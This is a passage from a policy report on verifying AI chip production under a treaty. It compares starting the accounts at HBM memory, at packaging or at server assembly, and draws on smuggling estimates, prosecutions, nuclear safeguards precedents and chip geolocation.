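After the control took effect, HBM reportedly continued to reach China inside other chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie alleged that a distributor of Samsung's memory was supplying it to a chip-design company, which had a packager combine it with a cheap, slow logic die. The product was legal to send to China because its performance was below the limit for processors. Buyers there could then recover the memory and use it in AI chips.

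Part of the evidence was a sharp rise in the distributor's revenue just after the control began. That is suggestive, but a distributor's sales can rise for other reasons. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed this particular trade had stopped, because the distributor's revenue had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis publicised the matter.

It apparently continued in other forms. Wang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that companies in third countries were shipping partly assembled systems or modules that don't count as finished accelerators, and that Chinese firms could recover the HBM from them. Reuters' sources said in October that Chinese chipmakers were looking for HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price.

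Nobody knows how much HBM has been smuggled this way. Epoch AI estimates the amount by assuming that two distributors' revenue above its usual level came from selling smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte. At that price, an extra $100 million of revenue would represent 6.7 million gigabytes, enough for about 69,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent enough for only about 23,000. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, which it calls highly speculative, is enough smuggled HBM for 80,000 950DTs.

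A count at the packaging plant would not have detected the trade that SemiAnalysis described. Every stack that entered the plant came out inside a finished chip, so the numbers would have matched. The controls lawfully stopped applying to the stacks once they were part of an exempt product, and the buyer could later remove them from it.

Nuclear safeguards have a stricter rule for this situation. Under paragraph 11 of INFCIRC/153, nuclear material stays under safeguards, even when it is put inside something else, until the IAEA determines that it has been used up, has become too dilute to be usable, or is "practicably irrecoverable".

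A chip agreement could adopt the same principle. Each stack would stay in the memory accounts until it went into a declared accelerator, which would have its own entry, or until inspectors saw it destroyed. A stack inside a network chip would stay in the accounts as part of that chip, and the chip's owner would have to report where it went. This would be a lot of work for a common component, but so little HBM goes to anything except AI that the number of affected products should be manageable.

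The serial numbers on HBM stacks would make the rule easier to enforce. If an inspector tested an Ascend chip and found a stack that was recorded as part of a network chip in Malaysia, somebody would have to explain how it had moved.

### Accelerators without HBM

Even a perfect record of HBM would miss AI chips that use another kind of memory. This gap can be large, as Huawei's production in 2026 shows.

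In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would be unable to make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They thought slower types of memory were unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Only half of them use HBM from any source, including the old stockpile and smuggling. The other 750,000 are 950PRs.

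Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is close to LPDDR, a type used in phones, partly because its bandwidth is so low. In a picture that supposedly shows the chip, the memory also sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei hasn't published enough detail to settle the question, and the memory could be a custom design somewhere between LPDDR and HBM. A company can give its memory any name it likes, so a treaty should define HBM by measured bandwidth, as the American rule does.

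The 950PR has the same compute die as the 950DT, which has about half the arithmetic performance of an NVIDIA H100. On that basis, 750,000 of the 950PR chips are equivalent to about 380,000 H100s, or 43% of the total computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. An inspector who relied on HBM records would miss all of these chips.

The 950PR is slower at writing answers, but Huawei designed it for an earlier stage called prefill, in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs more arithmetic for each byte the chip reads, so slow memory delays it less. A company can use 950PRs for prefill and save its scarce HBM chips for writing the answers.

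NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell matches the 950PR in bandwidth and low-precision arithmetic, and it uses GDDR7, the ordinary memory of graphics cards. About seven of them have the arithmetic performance of one B300. Epoch AI suspects that American AI companies may also be using them for prefill, but it has no figures for how many.

Other designers put the memory on the logic die itself. By the makers' own figures, Groq's first chip has about 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, and Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip nearly as large as a whole wafer, has 44 gigabytes. On-chip memory is extremely fast but takes up space that could hold processing circuits. A model with 70 gigabytes of weights would need at least 305 of the Groq chips, or two from Cerebras, just to store them. Epoch AI's component estimates cover only the four largest designers, so it is hard to say how much of the world's AI work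 runs on such machines. But NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, so the approach may become more common.

Adding other types of memory to the ledger wouldn't be practical. LPDDR goes into phones and laptops, and GDDR goes into gaming computers, so inspectors would have to follow enormous numbers of parts that have nothing to do with AI. On-chip memory isn't a separate part that inspectors could follow, so the first place to count a Groq or Cerebras chip is the foundry that makes it.

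## Starting at packaging

A packaging plant joins logic dies to their memory, producing the first object in the supply chain that inspectors can test, mark and count as one AI chip. If accounting began here, inspectors would not have to follow every phone processor through a foundry or guess how much computing power a designer will build around each stack of HBM. But they would have no record of dies and memory sent to a packaging plant outside the agreement.

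### How loose parts become one accelerator

*AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the original version of TSMC's CoWoS process. It starts with the interposer, the layer of wiring that connects the dies. TSMC etches holes into a blank silicon wafer, fills them with copper and builds thin layers of wiring on top. The interposer contains no transistors, so a foundry doesn't need its most advanced equipment to make one.

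A machine then places tested logic dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder that connects them. The plant fills the gaps with resin, encloses the dies and grinds the back of the wafer to expose the copper, leaving the wafer about a tenth of a millimetre thick. It then saws the wafer into separate assemblies and mounts each one on a substrate. In the final test, the processor runs with its own memory for the first time.

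A treaty has to specify which of these steps creates the first entry. The final test would be too late, for the same reason that a foundry's accounts shouldn't begin with good dies. Mounting on the substrate is a better choice, because by then each accelerator is a separate object. The plant would also have to record dies and stacks as they arrive, because some assemblies fail before they are mounted on a substrate.

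The rule shouldn't define packaging by a particular technique. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found that the B200 uses a newer version of CoWoS that replaces the full silicon interposer with small silicon bridges. A treaty that defined advanced packaging as mounting dies on a silicon interposer would not have covered NVIDIA's main product of 2025.

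TSMC plans to replace even the wafer with a rectangular panel. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) forecasts full mass production in 2028 or 2029, starting with an NVIDIA chip. It would be safer to define packaging by its result, for example as any process that joins a logic die to other dies in a package whose performance exceeds the treaty's threshold.

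### A balance for the B200

To convert accelerators into packaging wafers, Epoch AI uses this formula:

CoWoS wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

It estimates the number of packages per wafer from the area of the parts. A B200 has two logic dies of about 800 mm² and eight HBM stacks of 121 mm², or 2,568 mm² in all. Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by that gives 27 packages. But the parts need gaps between them, and rectangular packages don't fill the edge of a round wafer, so about 16 is more realistic.

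Epoch AI uses a range of 65 to 95% for the B200's packaging yield. The table tracks 1,000 wafers, assuming a yield of 95%.

| | B200 packages | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 16,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| Passed | 15,200 | 30,400 | 121,600 |
| Failed | 800 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

An inspector can compare the top row with records from the foundry and the memory makers. Substrates provide another check because each package needs one and they usually come from a different supplier. To hide 100 accelerators, the plant would have to explain what happened to 200 dies, 800 stacks and 100 substrates.

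The easiest explanation would be that 100 more packages had failed. Epoch AI assumes that nobody can recover the dies and memory from a failed package, so the plant should have 800 whole failed packages to show an inspector. Since companies in China have reportedly recovered HBM from other finished chips, inspectors should also watch the plant destroy the failed packages.

A packaging plant could hide less by misreporting its yield than a foundry could. TSMC now loses fewer than one package in fifty, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). If a plant with a true yield of 98% reported 95%, it could hide 480 accelerators in the batch above, but it would have to produce 480 convincing failed packages in their place. Epoch AI puts the yield of the B200's logic dies at only 40 to 70%, so a dishonest foundry could hide much more. The riskiest time at a packaging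 plant would be the first months of a new process, when nobody knows what yield to expect. The B200's version of CoWoS went through such a period, and a design change fixed its yield problem only in late 2024.

Inspectors would also need a parts list for every version of a product. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) explains that the H100's package has six places for memory, but the main 80-gigabyte version uses five stacks and a blank piece of silicon for structural support. An inspector who assumed six stacks per package would conclude that the plant had used 20% more memory than it received.

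### The case for counting packages

After packaging, inspectors have one object to follow instead of ten (two dies and eight memory stacks, for a B200). Packaging is also the last convenient time to record which parts are inside, because the plant handles them separately just before joining them.

Nearly all of the work at these plants is for AI. In 2023, Patel and colleagues said AI already accounted for the vast majority of demand for CoWoS, and listed its other uses as network chips, supercomputers and reprogrammable chips. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025 support this.

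The packaging industry is also concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that no alternative to TSMC's packaging has comparable scale or yield. They argue that this concentration, along with similar concentration in memory and logic, makes it feasible to monitor production and, in the worst case, halt it. However, they want to track chips from fabrication onwards, so their argument supports putting inspectors in packaging plants but not starting the accounts there.

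### Will packaging stay concentrated?

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below are analysts' estimates. The 2023 to 2025 figures are the ones Epoch AI uses, and the 2026 forecast is from TrendForce.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 |

Forecasts for 2026 have risen quickly. DIGITIMES earlier projected 88,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, and Epoch AI's methodology uses 90,000 to 110,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts the figure at 130,000 and says TSMC plans to reach 260,000 by 2028. An inspectorate staffed for the DIGITIMES forecast would be about a third too small for 130,000 wafers a month.

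These figures are a poor guide to the number of chips, because the number per wafer varies. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply about 25 of Amazon's Trainium2 accelerators per wafer (roughly 1.2 million chips from 48,000 wafers), compared with about 16 B200s. Newer packages are larger still. Only about seven of the largest that TSMC now makes fit on a wafer, using about 45% of its area, according to *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026). The accounts should therefore be kept in packages, with wafers used only as a check.

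Even this expansion hasn't satisfied demand. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* also describes pressure on packaging capacity from NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin chips. Customers have a good reason to look elsewhere, and several other companies want their business:

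- **ASE**, a Taiwanese OSAT, owns SPIL, one of the few companies with both a licence for TSMC's original CoWoS process and the equipment to use it, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* reports.
- **Amkor** has also gained orders that TSMC couldn't fill, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026).
- **Intel** offers its own technique, EMIB, and can do the work in the United States. The website Live in the Future says it is also expanding its packaging plant in Penang, Malaysia.
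- **Samsung** has a competing process called I-Cube and was already packaging some of Baidu's accelerators in 2023.

In its June report, TrendForce expected TSMC's OSAT partners to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would give them between a quarter and a third of the combined total. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that NVIDIA would need 595,000 wafers in 2026 and get 510,000 of them from TSMC, so about one in seven would come from other suppliers.

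黃 is sceptical that customers will leave TSMC soon. Qualifying another supplier and moving production takes two or three years, Intel's other main packaging process mostly serves its own products, and Samsung has less experience of mass production. 黃 is probably right about TSMC's lead, but inspectors can work with several companies as long as the list of plants is short and complete. Outside China, the list will probably remain short for the next few years, though it will include more companies and countries than it did in 2024.

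Inspectors may also get some warning of new plants. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. If equipment makers had to report their orders, inspectors could ask about a new line before it opened. They would learn less about second-hand machines or equipment that a country makes for itself.

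### Packaging at a plant outside the agreement

Huawei's Ascend 910C illustrates the main gap. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart several samples and found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The parts had reached Huawei separately, the dies through Sophgo and the memory at least partly from stocks bought before the American controls. If accounting had started at packaging, neither the dies nor the memory would have been recorded when they arrived in China.

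If China had been a party and the plant that made the 910C had been on the list, inspectors would have counted each accelerator as the plant finished it, but they wouldn't have known how many more dies Huawei had in storage. If the plant had not been on the list, they would have learned about the 910C only when somebody bought one and opened it.

An undeclared plant could be small. To make 100,000 accelerators of the B200's size in a year with a 95% yield, it would need to process about 550 wafers a month, less than half a percent of TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026. Even with a 65% yield, it would need only about 800. The parts would be harder to get. At a 95% yield, the plant would use about 210,000 logic dies and 840,000 HBM stacks. If accounting began at packaging, nobody would have a record of those parts to check.

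The owner of a CoWoS line might not have to build it from scratch. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that some lines for packaging phone chips had spare capacity that TSMC could use for parts of the CoWoS process, including plating, grinding, moulding and placing the dies. Converting such a line would still take extra equipment and a lot of practice. But a list of CoWoS plants would leave out many of the places where a government might try to copy the process.

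Patel and colleagues explain that OSATs such as ASE and Amkor have to buy silicon interposers or bridges from a foundry like UMC. A treaty could require foundries to report these sales, so that a large order from an unlisted packager would attract attention. This wouldn't help detect a company that had its own foundry or a cooperative one nearby.

TSMC has also held large die banks. In 2023 NVIDIA ordered H100 wafers well before TSMC had the capacity to package them, and TSMC stored them. Accounts that began at packaging would not have shown whether part of that stock went to another plant.

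Some AI chips without HBM, such as NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 and Groq's first chip, don't need advanced packaging either. A treaty could include these chips when they leave ordinary packaging plants, but inspectors would then have to visit factories that mostly handle chips for phones, cars and household appliances.

### China's packaging industry

Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry. Asia Times describes it as large, sophisticated and relatively immune to American restrictions. Tom's Hardware names HBM and wafer fabrication, not packaging, as the main bottlenecks for Chinese accelerators.

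SJ Semiconductor is probably the most important company for AI chips. The foundry SMIC and China's largest packager, JCET, set it up in 2014. SMIC sold its shares in 2021, but The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) says SMIC and SJ still work together closely. Packages that combine several chips brought in 5.3% of SJ's revenue in 2022 and more than 56% by mid-2025.

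According to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026), in 2024 SJ had about 85% of China's market for 2.5D packaging, the general name for processes like CoWoS. That was about 8% of the world market. One customer provided 74% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. Inspectors would want to know who that customer is, but they would currently have to ask because the company's prospectus calls it only "customer A".

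Chinese packagers seem to lose more chips than TSMC does. TrendForce reported that industry sources told CSIS about 75% of 910Cs had come through advanced packaging, which is probably the yield. At that rate, and at two dies per accelerator, the 2 million TSMC dies that CSIS believes Huawei obtained would make 750,000 working accelerators, and another 250,000 would fail. Those losses are expensive, but a government that badly wanted the chips could accept them.

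China is also building a lot of new packaging capacity. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counts nearly ten large projects announced between May and July 2026, worth almost 40 billion yuan ($5.9 billion). Some of them are for cars or memory. The projects will take years to complete, and JCET's new Shanghai plant for servers and high-end GPUs should start production in the second half of 2028. SJ has begun building a 10-billion-yuan plant in the same part of the city, according to DIGITIMES's *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*.

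Starting at packaging would therefore work much better with China in the agreement than without it. If China joined, these companies would declare their plants, keep records and admit inspectors, and the remaining risk would be secret packaging lines. Otherwise, China could package any dies and memory it obtained, and the accounts would not cover the resulting chips.

### Dies that cross a border first

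A die is often made in one country and packaged in another. TSMC has been sending Blackwell wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, and in September 2026 AsiaAI.FYI still treated it as an open question how much of Arizona's output could be packaged in the United States. The HBM usually comes from South Korea. A single B200 can therefore combine American dies and South Korean memory, which become an accelerator when they are packaged in Taiwan.

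If accounting started at packaging, Taiwan would make the first entry for these chips, and the United States would have nothing to record when the wafers left Arizona. Suppose TSMC shipped 40,000 good dies and only 39,000 arrived. The missing 1,000 would be enough for 500 B200s. TSMC would presumably notice, since it runs both plants, but it wouldn't have to tell any inspector.

One simple remedy would be to adapt the uranium rules. Paragraph 34 of INFCIRC/153 requires states to report some exports and imports before full accountancy begins. For chips, the exporting government could report the number of dies in each shipment and their destination plant, and the importing government could report how many arrived. Inspectors would compare the two reports without keeping full accounts at the foundry.

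Governments would also have to agree who is responsible for dies in transit. Under paragraph 91 of INFCIRC/153, the two states choose the point where responsibility for nuclear material passes from one to the other, which can be no later than the material's arrival. A chip agreement could use almost the same words. It should make the state where the dies are located responsible, not the owner's home state, because NVIDIA may own chips in several countries without ever handling them.

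If accounting started at packaging, Taiwan would record most of the world's leading accelerators, including those made from American wafers, although most of them soon go abroad. If national limits applied to the country that first recorded each chip, Taiwan would use up its allowance on chips that end up in other countries. It would make more sense to apply the limits to the chips each country ends up with.

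Taiwan's status is another problem, since China would be unlikely to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a separate state. Taiwan isn't a member of the IAEA, but the agency has inspected its nuclear facilities for decades under an agreement that also involves the United States. A chip agreement would need a similar arrangement, which would matter far more because so many of the entries would come from Taiwan.

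The direction of trade may change before negotiators finish. Once Amkor's plant in Arizona opens, the United States would make the first entry for the chips packaged there, and Korean HBM would be shipped to the United States to be packaged with American dies. The export and import reports should therefore cover HBM as well as dies, and apply to every country that sends or receives either.

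## Starting at final server assembly or at the data centre

An agreement could begin its accounts once an assembler has built the packaged accelerators into a server, or later, once the server is running in a data centre. Both options are attractive because servers are easy to recognise and count. But by this stage the chips have spread from a handful of packaging plants to dozens of factories, warehouses and dealers, and smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of them.

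### From the package to the customer

A typical NVIDIA server has eight accelerators on one large board. The assembler installs the board in a case with ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling, then runs the machine under load to find faults. Bigger systems leave the factory as whole racks weighing more than a tonne. NVIDIA also sells some accelerators as separate cards that fit into slots in many ordinary servers.

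Many companies can assemble servers because the work needs no scarce machinery. By contrast, TSMC makes most of the logic dies and does most of the packaging, and three companies make nearly all the HBM. NVIDIA alone names six contract manufacturers for servers, and its component manufacturing and final assembly are concentrated in five countries and territories. Other companies, including Supermicro, Dell, Asus and Aivres, sell servers under their own brands. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, identifies all four as suppliers of machines that reached the black market or a company under suspicion, though a supplier may not have known where its machines were going. Together with NVIDIA's six manufacturers, that makes at least ten companies, not counting those that build servers only for Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's chips.

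The company that assembles a server often doesn't sell it to the user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a chip sold abroad may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. The resellers can be fairly small and work in several countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes one, International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with an Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. If accounting began at assembly, all these dealers would have to keep records, because a server could disappear while any of them owned it.

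### The case for counting finished machines

A finished server has a serial number on the case, and the assembler already records it for invoices and repairs. Inspectors can switch the machine on, read the identifiers of the accelerators inside and run a standard program to measure their performance. They don't need a foundry's yields, a designer's circuit files or test equipment made for one die. The accounts would still show how many machines each customer was buying, which cloud companies would probably object to, but they wouldn't include the most closely guarded manufacturing secrets.

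Tracking chips from an earlier stage has usually taken a lot of labour. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies used to have employees watch a production run at the foundry, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. It describes this method as expensive and open to abuse. Servers take less work to track because eight accelerators, or 72 in the largest NVIDIA racks, move as one item.

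Inspectors could also open a random sample of servers instead of every one. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, but 1% of the servers are missing or are empty cases. Checking 300 servers at random would give an inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones.

Any agreement will need this kind of inspection at the start, wherever its accounting begins. Epoch AI measures stocks in H100-equivalents, units with the computing power of one NVIDIA H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025, which puts the total at roughly 22 million. Those chips have already left the packaging plants, so inspectors will have to count them at the data centres.

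### Inspectors at the gate of a missile plant

Arms control has a precedent for monitoring final assembly. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, at a plant in Votkinsk. The same plant was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and the first stages of the two looked very similar from the outside.

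Up to 30 American inspectors lived near the plant and monitored its exits around the clock. They did not go into the assembly halls. When a vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile came out, they could measure its load, and they later used an imaging machine to look inside the missile's canister. Up to eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The treaty allowed this monitoring for 13 years, until 2001.

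Inspectors at a server factory could similarly record the accelerators that arrive, scan the servers that leave and compare the totals, without watching the assembly. Their job would be easier in one respect, because they would only need to count legal goods correctly, while the INF inspectors had to tell a banned missile from a legal one that looked much the same.

But an SS-20 was about 16 metres long, so the inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry one. An accelerator fits in a rucksack, so inspectors at a server factory would have to consider every delivery van and perhaps every employee's bag. They would also have many more sites to monitor. The Americans had one plant to monitor in the Soviet Union, while NVIDIA counts 25 factory sites in Taiwan for a single generation of racks.

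Inspectors learned nothing about other factories by monitoring Votkinsk. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. A different Russian company had developed the missile, so American inspectors at Votkinsk would probably never have seen it. An undeclared server factory would pose a similar problem and be much easier to set up than a missile plant.

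### How many chips have smugglers taken?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. This is probably the unnamed source of Tavenner's figure of over 450,000. In computing power, the middle estimate is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, so it excludes those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Renting them was generally legal when Epoch AI made its estimate in April 2026.

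Nobody can count these chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. One starts from the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have described, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total because some of the allegations may be wrong and some of the chips may never have reached China, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling.

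A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that last step. Suppose half of the alleged chips arrived, which is 141,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 564,000, close to Epoch AI's middle figure of 530,000 for this method. If they detect 10%, the total is 1.4 million, and if they detect 80%, it is 176,000. Epoch AI considers detection rates across this range. It based its middle value of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

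The other method uses sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds chips for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years. Epoch AI combines the two results, giving more weight to the one based on known diversions.

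Other researchers have reached similar figures, including an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk who estimated 378,000 chips for the same two years. However, that estimate and Epoch AI's dealer model both draw on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It seems safe to say that smugglers took at least 100,000 chips and probably several times as many.

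### What prosecutors have charged

In the largest case, the US Department of Justice has charged several Supermicro employees, including an executive. According to Epoch AI's summary, prosecutors allege that the defendants sold servers worth $2.5 billion to an intermediary, which sent them to China through a network of brokers. They specifically allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and more generally that the brokers diverted most of the servers the intermediary had ordered. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

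Prosecutors also say that the intermediary had no room to store or use so many servers. If accounting had begun at assembly, Supermicro would have recorded the servers before shipping them, and the buyer would have been responsible for about 80,000 chips. An inspector who asked to see the chips would have found most of them missing. Accounting that began at the data centre would have missed the diverted servers, because they never reached a declared data centre, and the buyer would not have had to explain where they went.

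Other prosecutions involve far fewer chips. In a plea deal with Hao Global, an American company, prosecutors described the diversion of 1,776 H100s. Epoch AI says prosecutors believe these chips reached China.

The clearest example of a gap in stocks comes from reporting about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, worth $4.6 billion. NVIDIA inspected Megaspeed's sites and listed machines with the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. Nuclear accounting calls such a gap "material unaccounted for", and in both fields the gap alone doesn't show what happened to the material. The chips could have been in China, in transit or in a warehouse that NVIDIA hadn't visited, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having been smuggled. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, adds that Megaspeed's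 ultimate owners may have ties to China, which would make the gap more worrying but wouldn't show where the chips are.

Smugglers also work on a small scale. Kondi used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, averaging $268,000 each. In other purchases that Kondi found, Chinese universities and research institutes paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, an average shipment held perhaps nine chips, about one server's worth. An inspector who allowed a large distributor a 1% error would miss many shipments of this size.

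### Chips that left before assembly

The smuggling estimates leave out Huawei's logic dies from TSMC and its stockpile of foreign memory, which reached China as components rather than as finished accelerators. According to Patel and colleagues, the stored TSMC dies supplied Huawei's accelerator production through 2024 and 2025, and output would have been much lower without them.

After packaging losses, those dies would make about 750,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. That is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled in after manufacture, though many of the smuggled NVIDIA chips were more powerful. An agreement that started accounting at server assembly would have a record of the 910Cs only if China was a party and declared the factories that mounted them.

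Some finished accelerators also bypass server assembly plants. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where the seller gave a quantity, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings for separate cards about 400. CNAS warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. Someone may also have taken the cards out of servers, but if they left the factory as separate cards, accounts that began with servers would never have included them.

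The simplest remedy is to require an assembler to record each accelerator when it arrives, including those it resells as cards or keeps as spares. The assembler would then have to explain any difference between the number of accelerators it received and the number it shipped in servers. The rule would still not cover modules that a designer sold directly to a customer, unless the designer also had to report those sales.

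### What American policy tracks

The United States already regulates AI chips after they leave the factory, but its rules apply when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026, which also changed the controls on foundries, restricts exports, re-exports and transfers of AI chips to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the licences. This kind of licensing gives the government records of applications but doesn't provide a running count of chips.

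The Chip Security Act would come closer to accounting. Congress had not passed it by 4 December 2026 but was near to doing so. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and in July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill with two other export measures, which Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). This was the last approval they needed to go into the defence bill, and Congress expected to release the text within days, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

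The bill covers two American export categories, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In practice, these are advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, though the final text may differ. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for any covered product "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". The mechanism could be a signal-based location check, periodic audits at the customer's site or something else that the department accepts.

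Suppose a factory in Taiwan builds 1,000 servers, sends 300 to Malaysia and 400 to Texas, and keeps 300 in its warehouse. The requirement would apply to the 300 for Malaysia when they were exported. It would not apply to the 400 in Texas unless someone later sent them abroad, or to the 300 in the warehouse until they moved or changed hands. This is reasonable for an export control, since the American government isn't trying to keep chips from American companies. An agreement that limited the United States as well as China would need to account for all 1,000.

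Rehman, who has no legal training, points to a clause that would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and argues that the record should be compulsory because a later treaty could use it. This is a good suggestion because inspectors drawing up an opening inventory could compare the record with what foreign data centres declared. They would still need a separate source for machines that had never left the United States.

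Some tracking already happens without the bill. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments at high risk of diversion. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that non-US cloud companies renting out its chips would have to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even if all of them were B200s, they would provide only about 1% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

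### Checking on a chip after its sale

Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared five ways of checking where a chip is: site visits, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. According to Tavenner's interview, only site visits and a type of geolocation based on signal delay met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and site visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based geolocation. They still recommend visits as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

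The signal check times a message from a trusted server to the chip and back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres away, because the message had to travel both ways. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, because nothing can make the signal travel faster.

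The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure reported by Voltgrid News. That is enough to show that a server sold to Malaysia isn't in Beijing, but not to reliably tell two nearby data centres apart. Parts of Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor are less than 20 miles apart, so if the two countries had separate limits, inspectors would sometimes need to visit to find out which country the chips were in. The method also can't show who is using a chip.

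It also depends on trusting the chip's identity. Voltgrid News reports that the signed messages behind Fleet Intelligence work only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s and H200s, from the generation before Blackwell. Many of these will remain in use for years, and inspectors would have to count them by hand.

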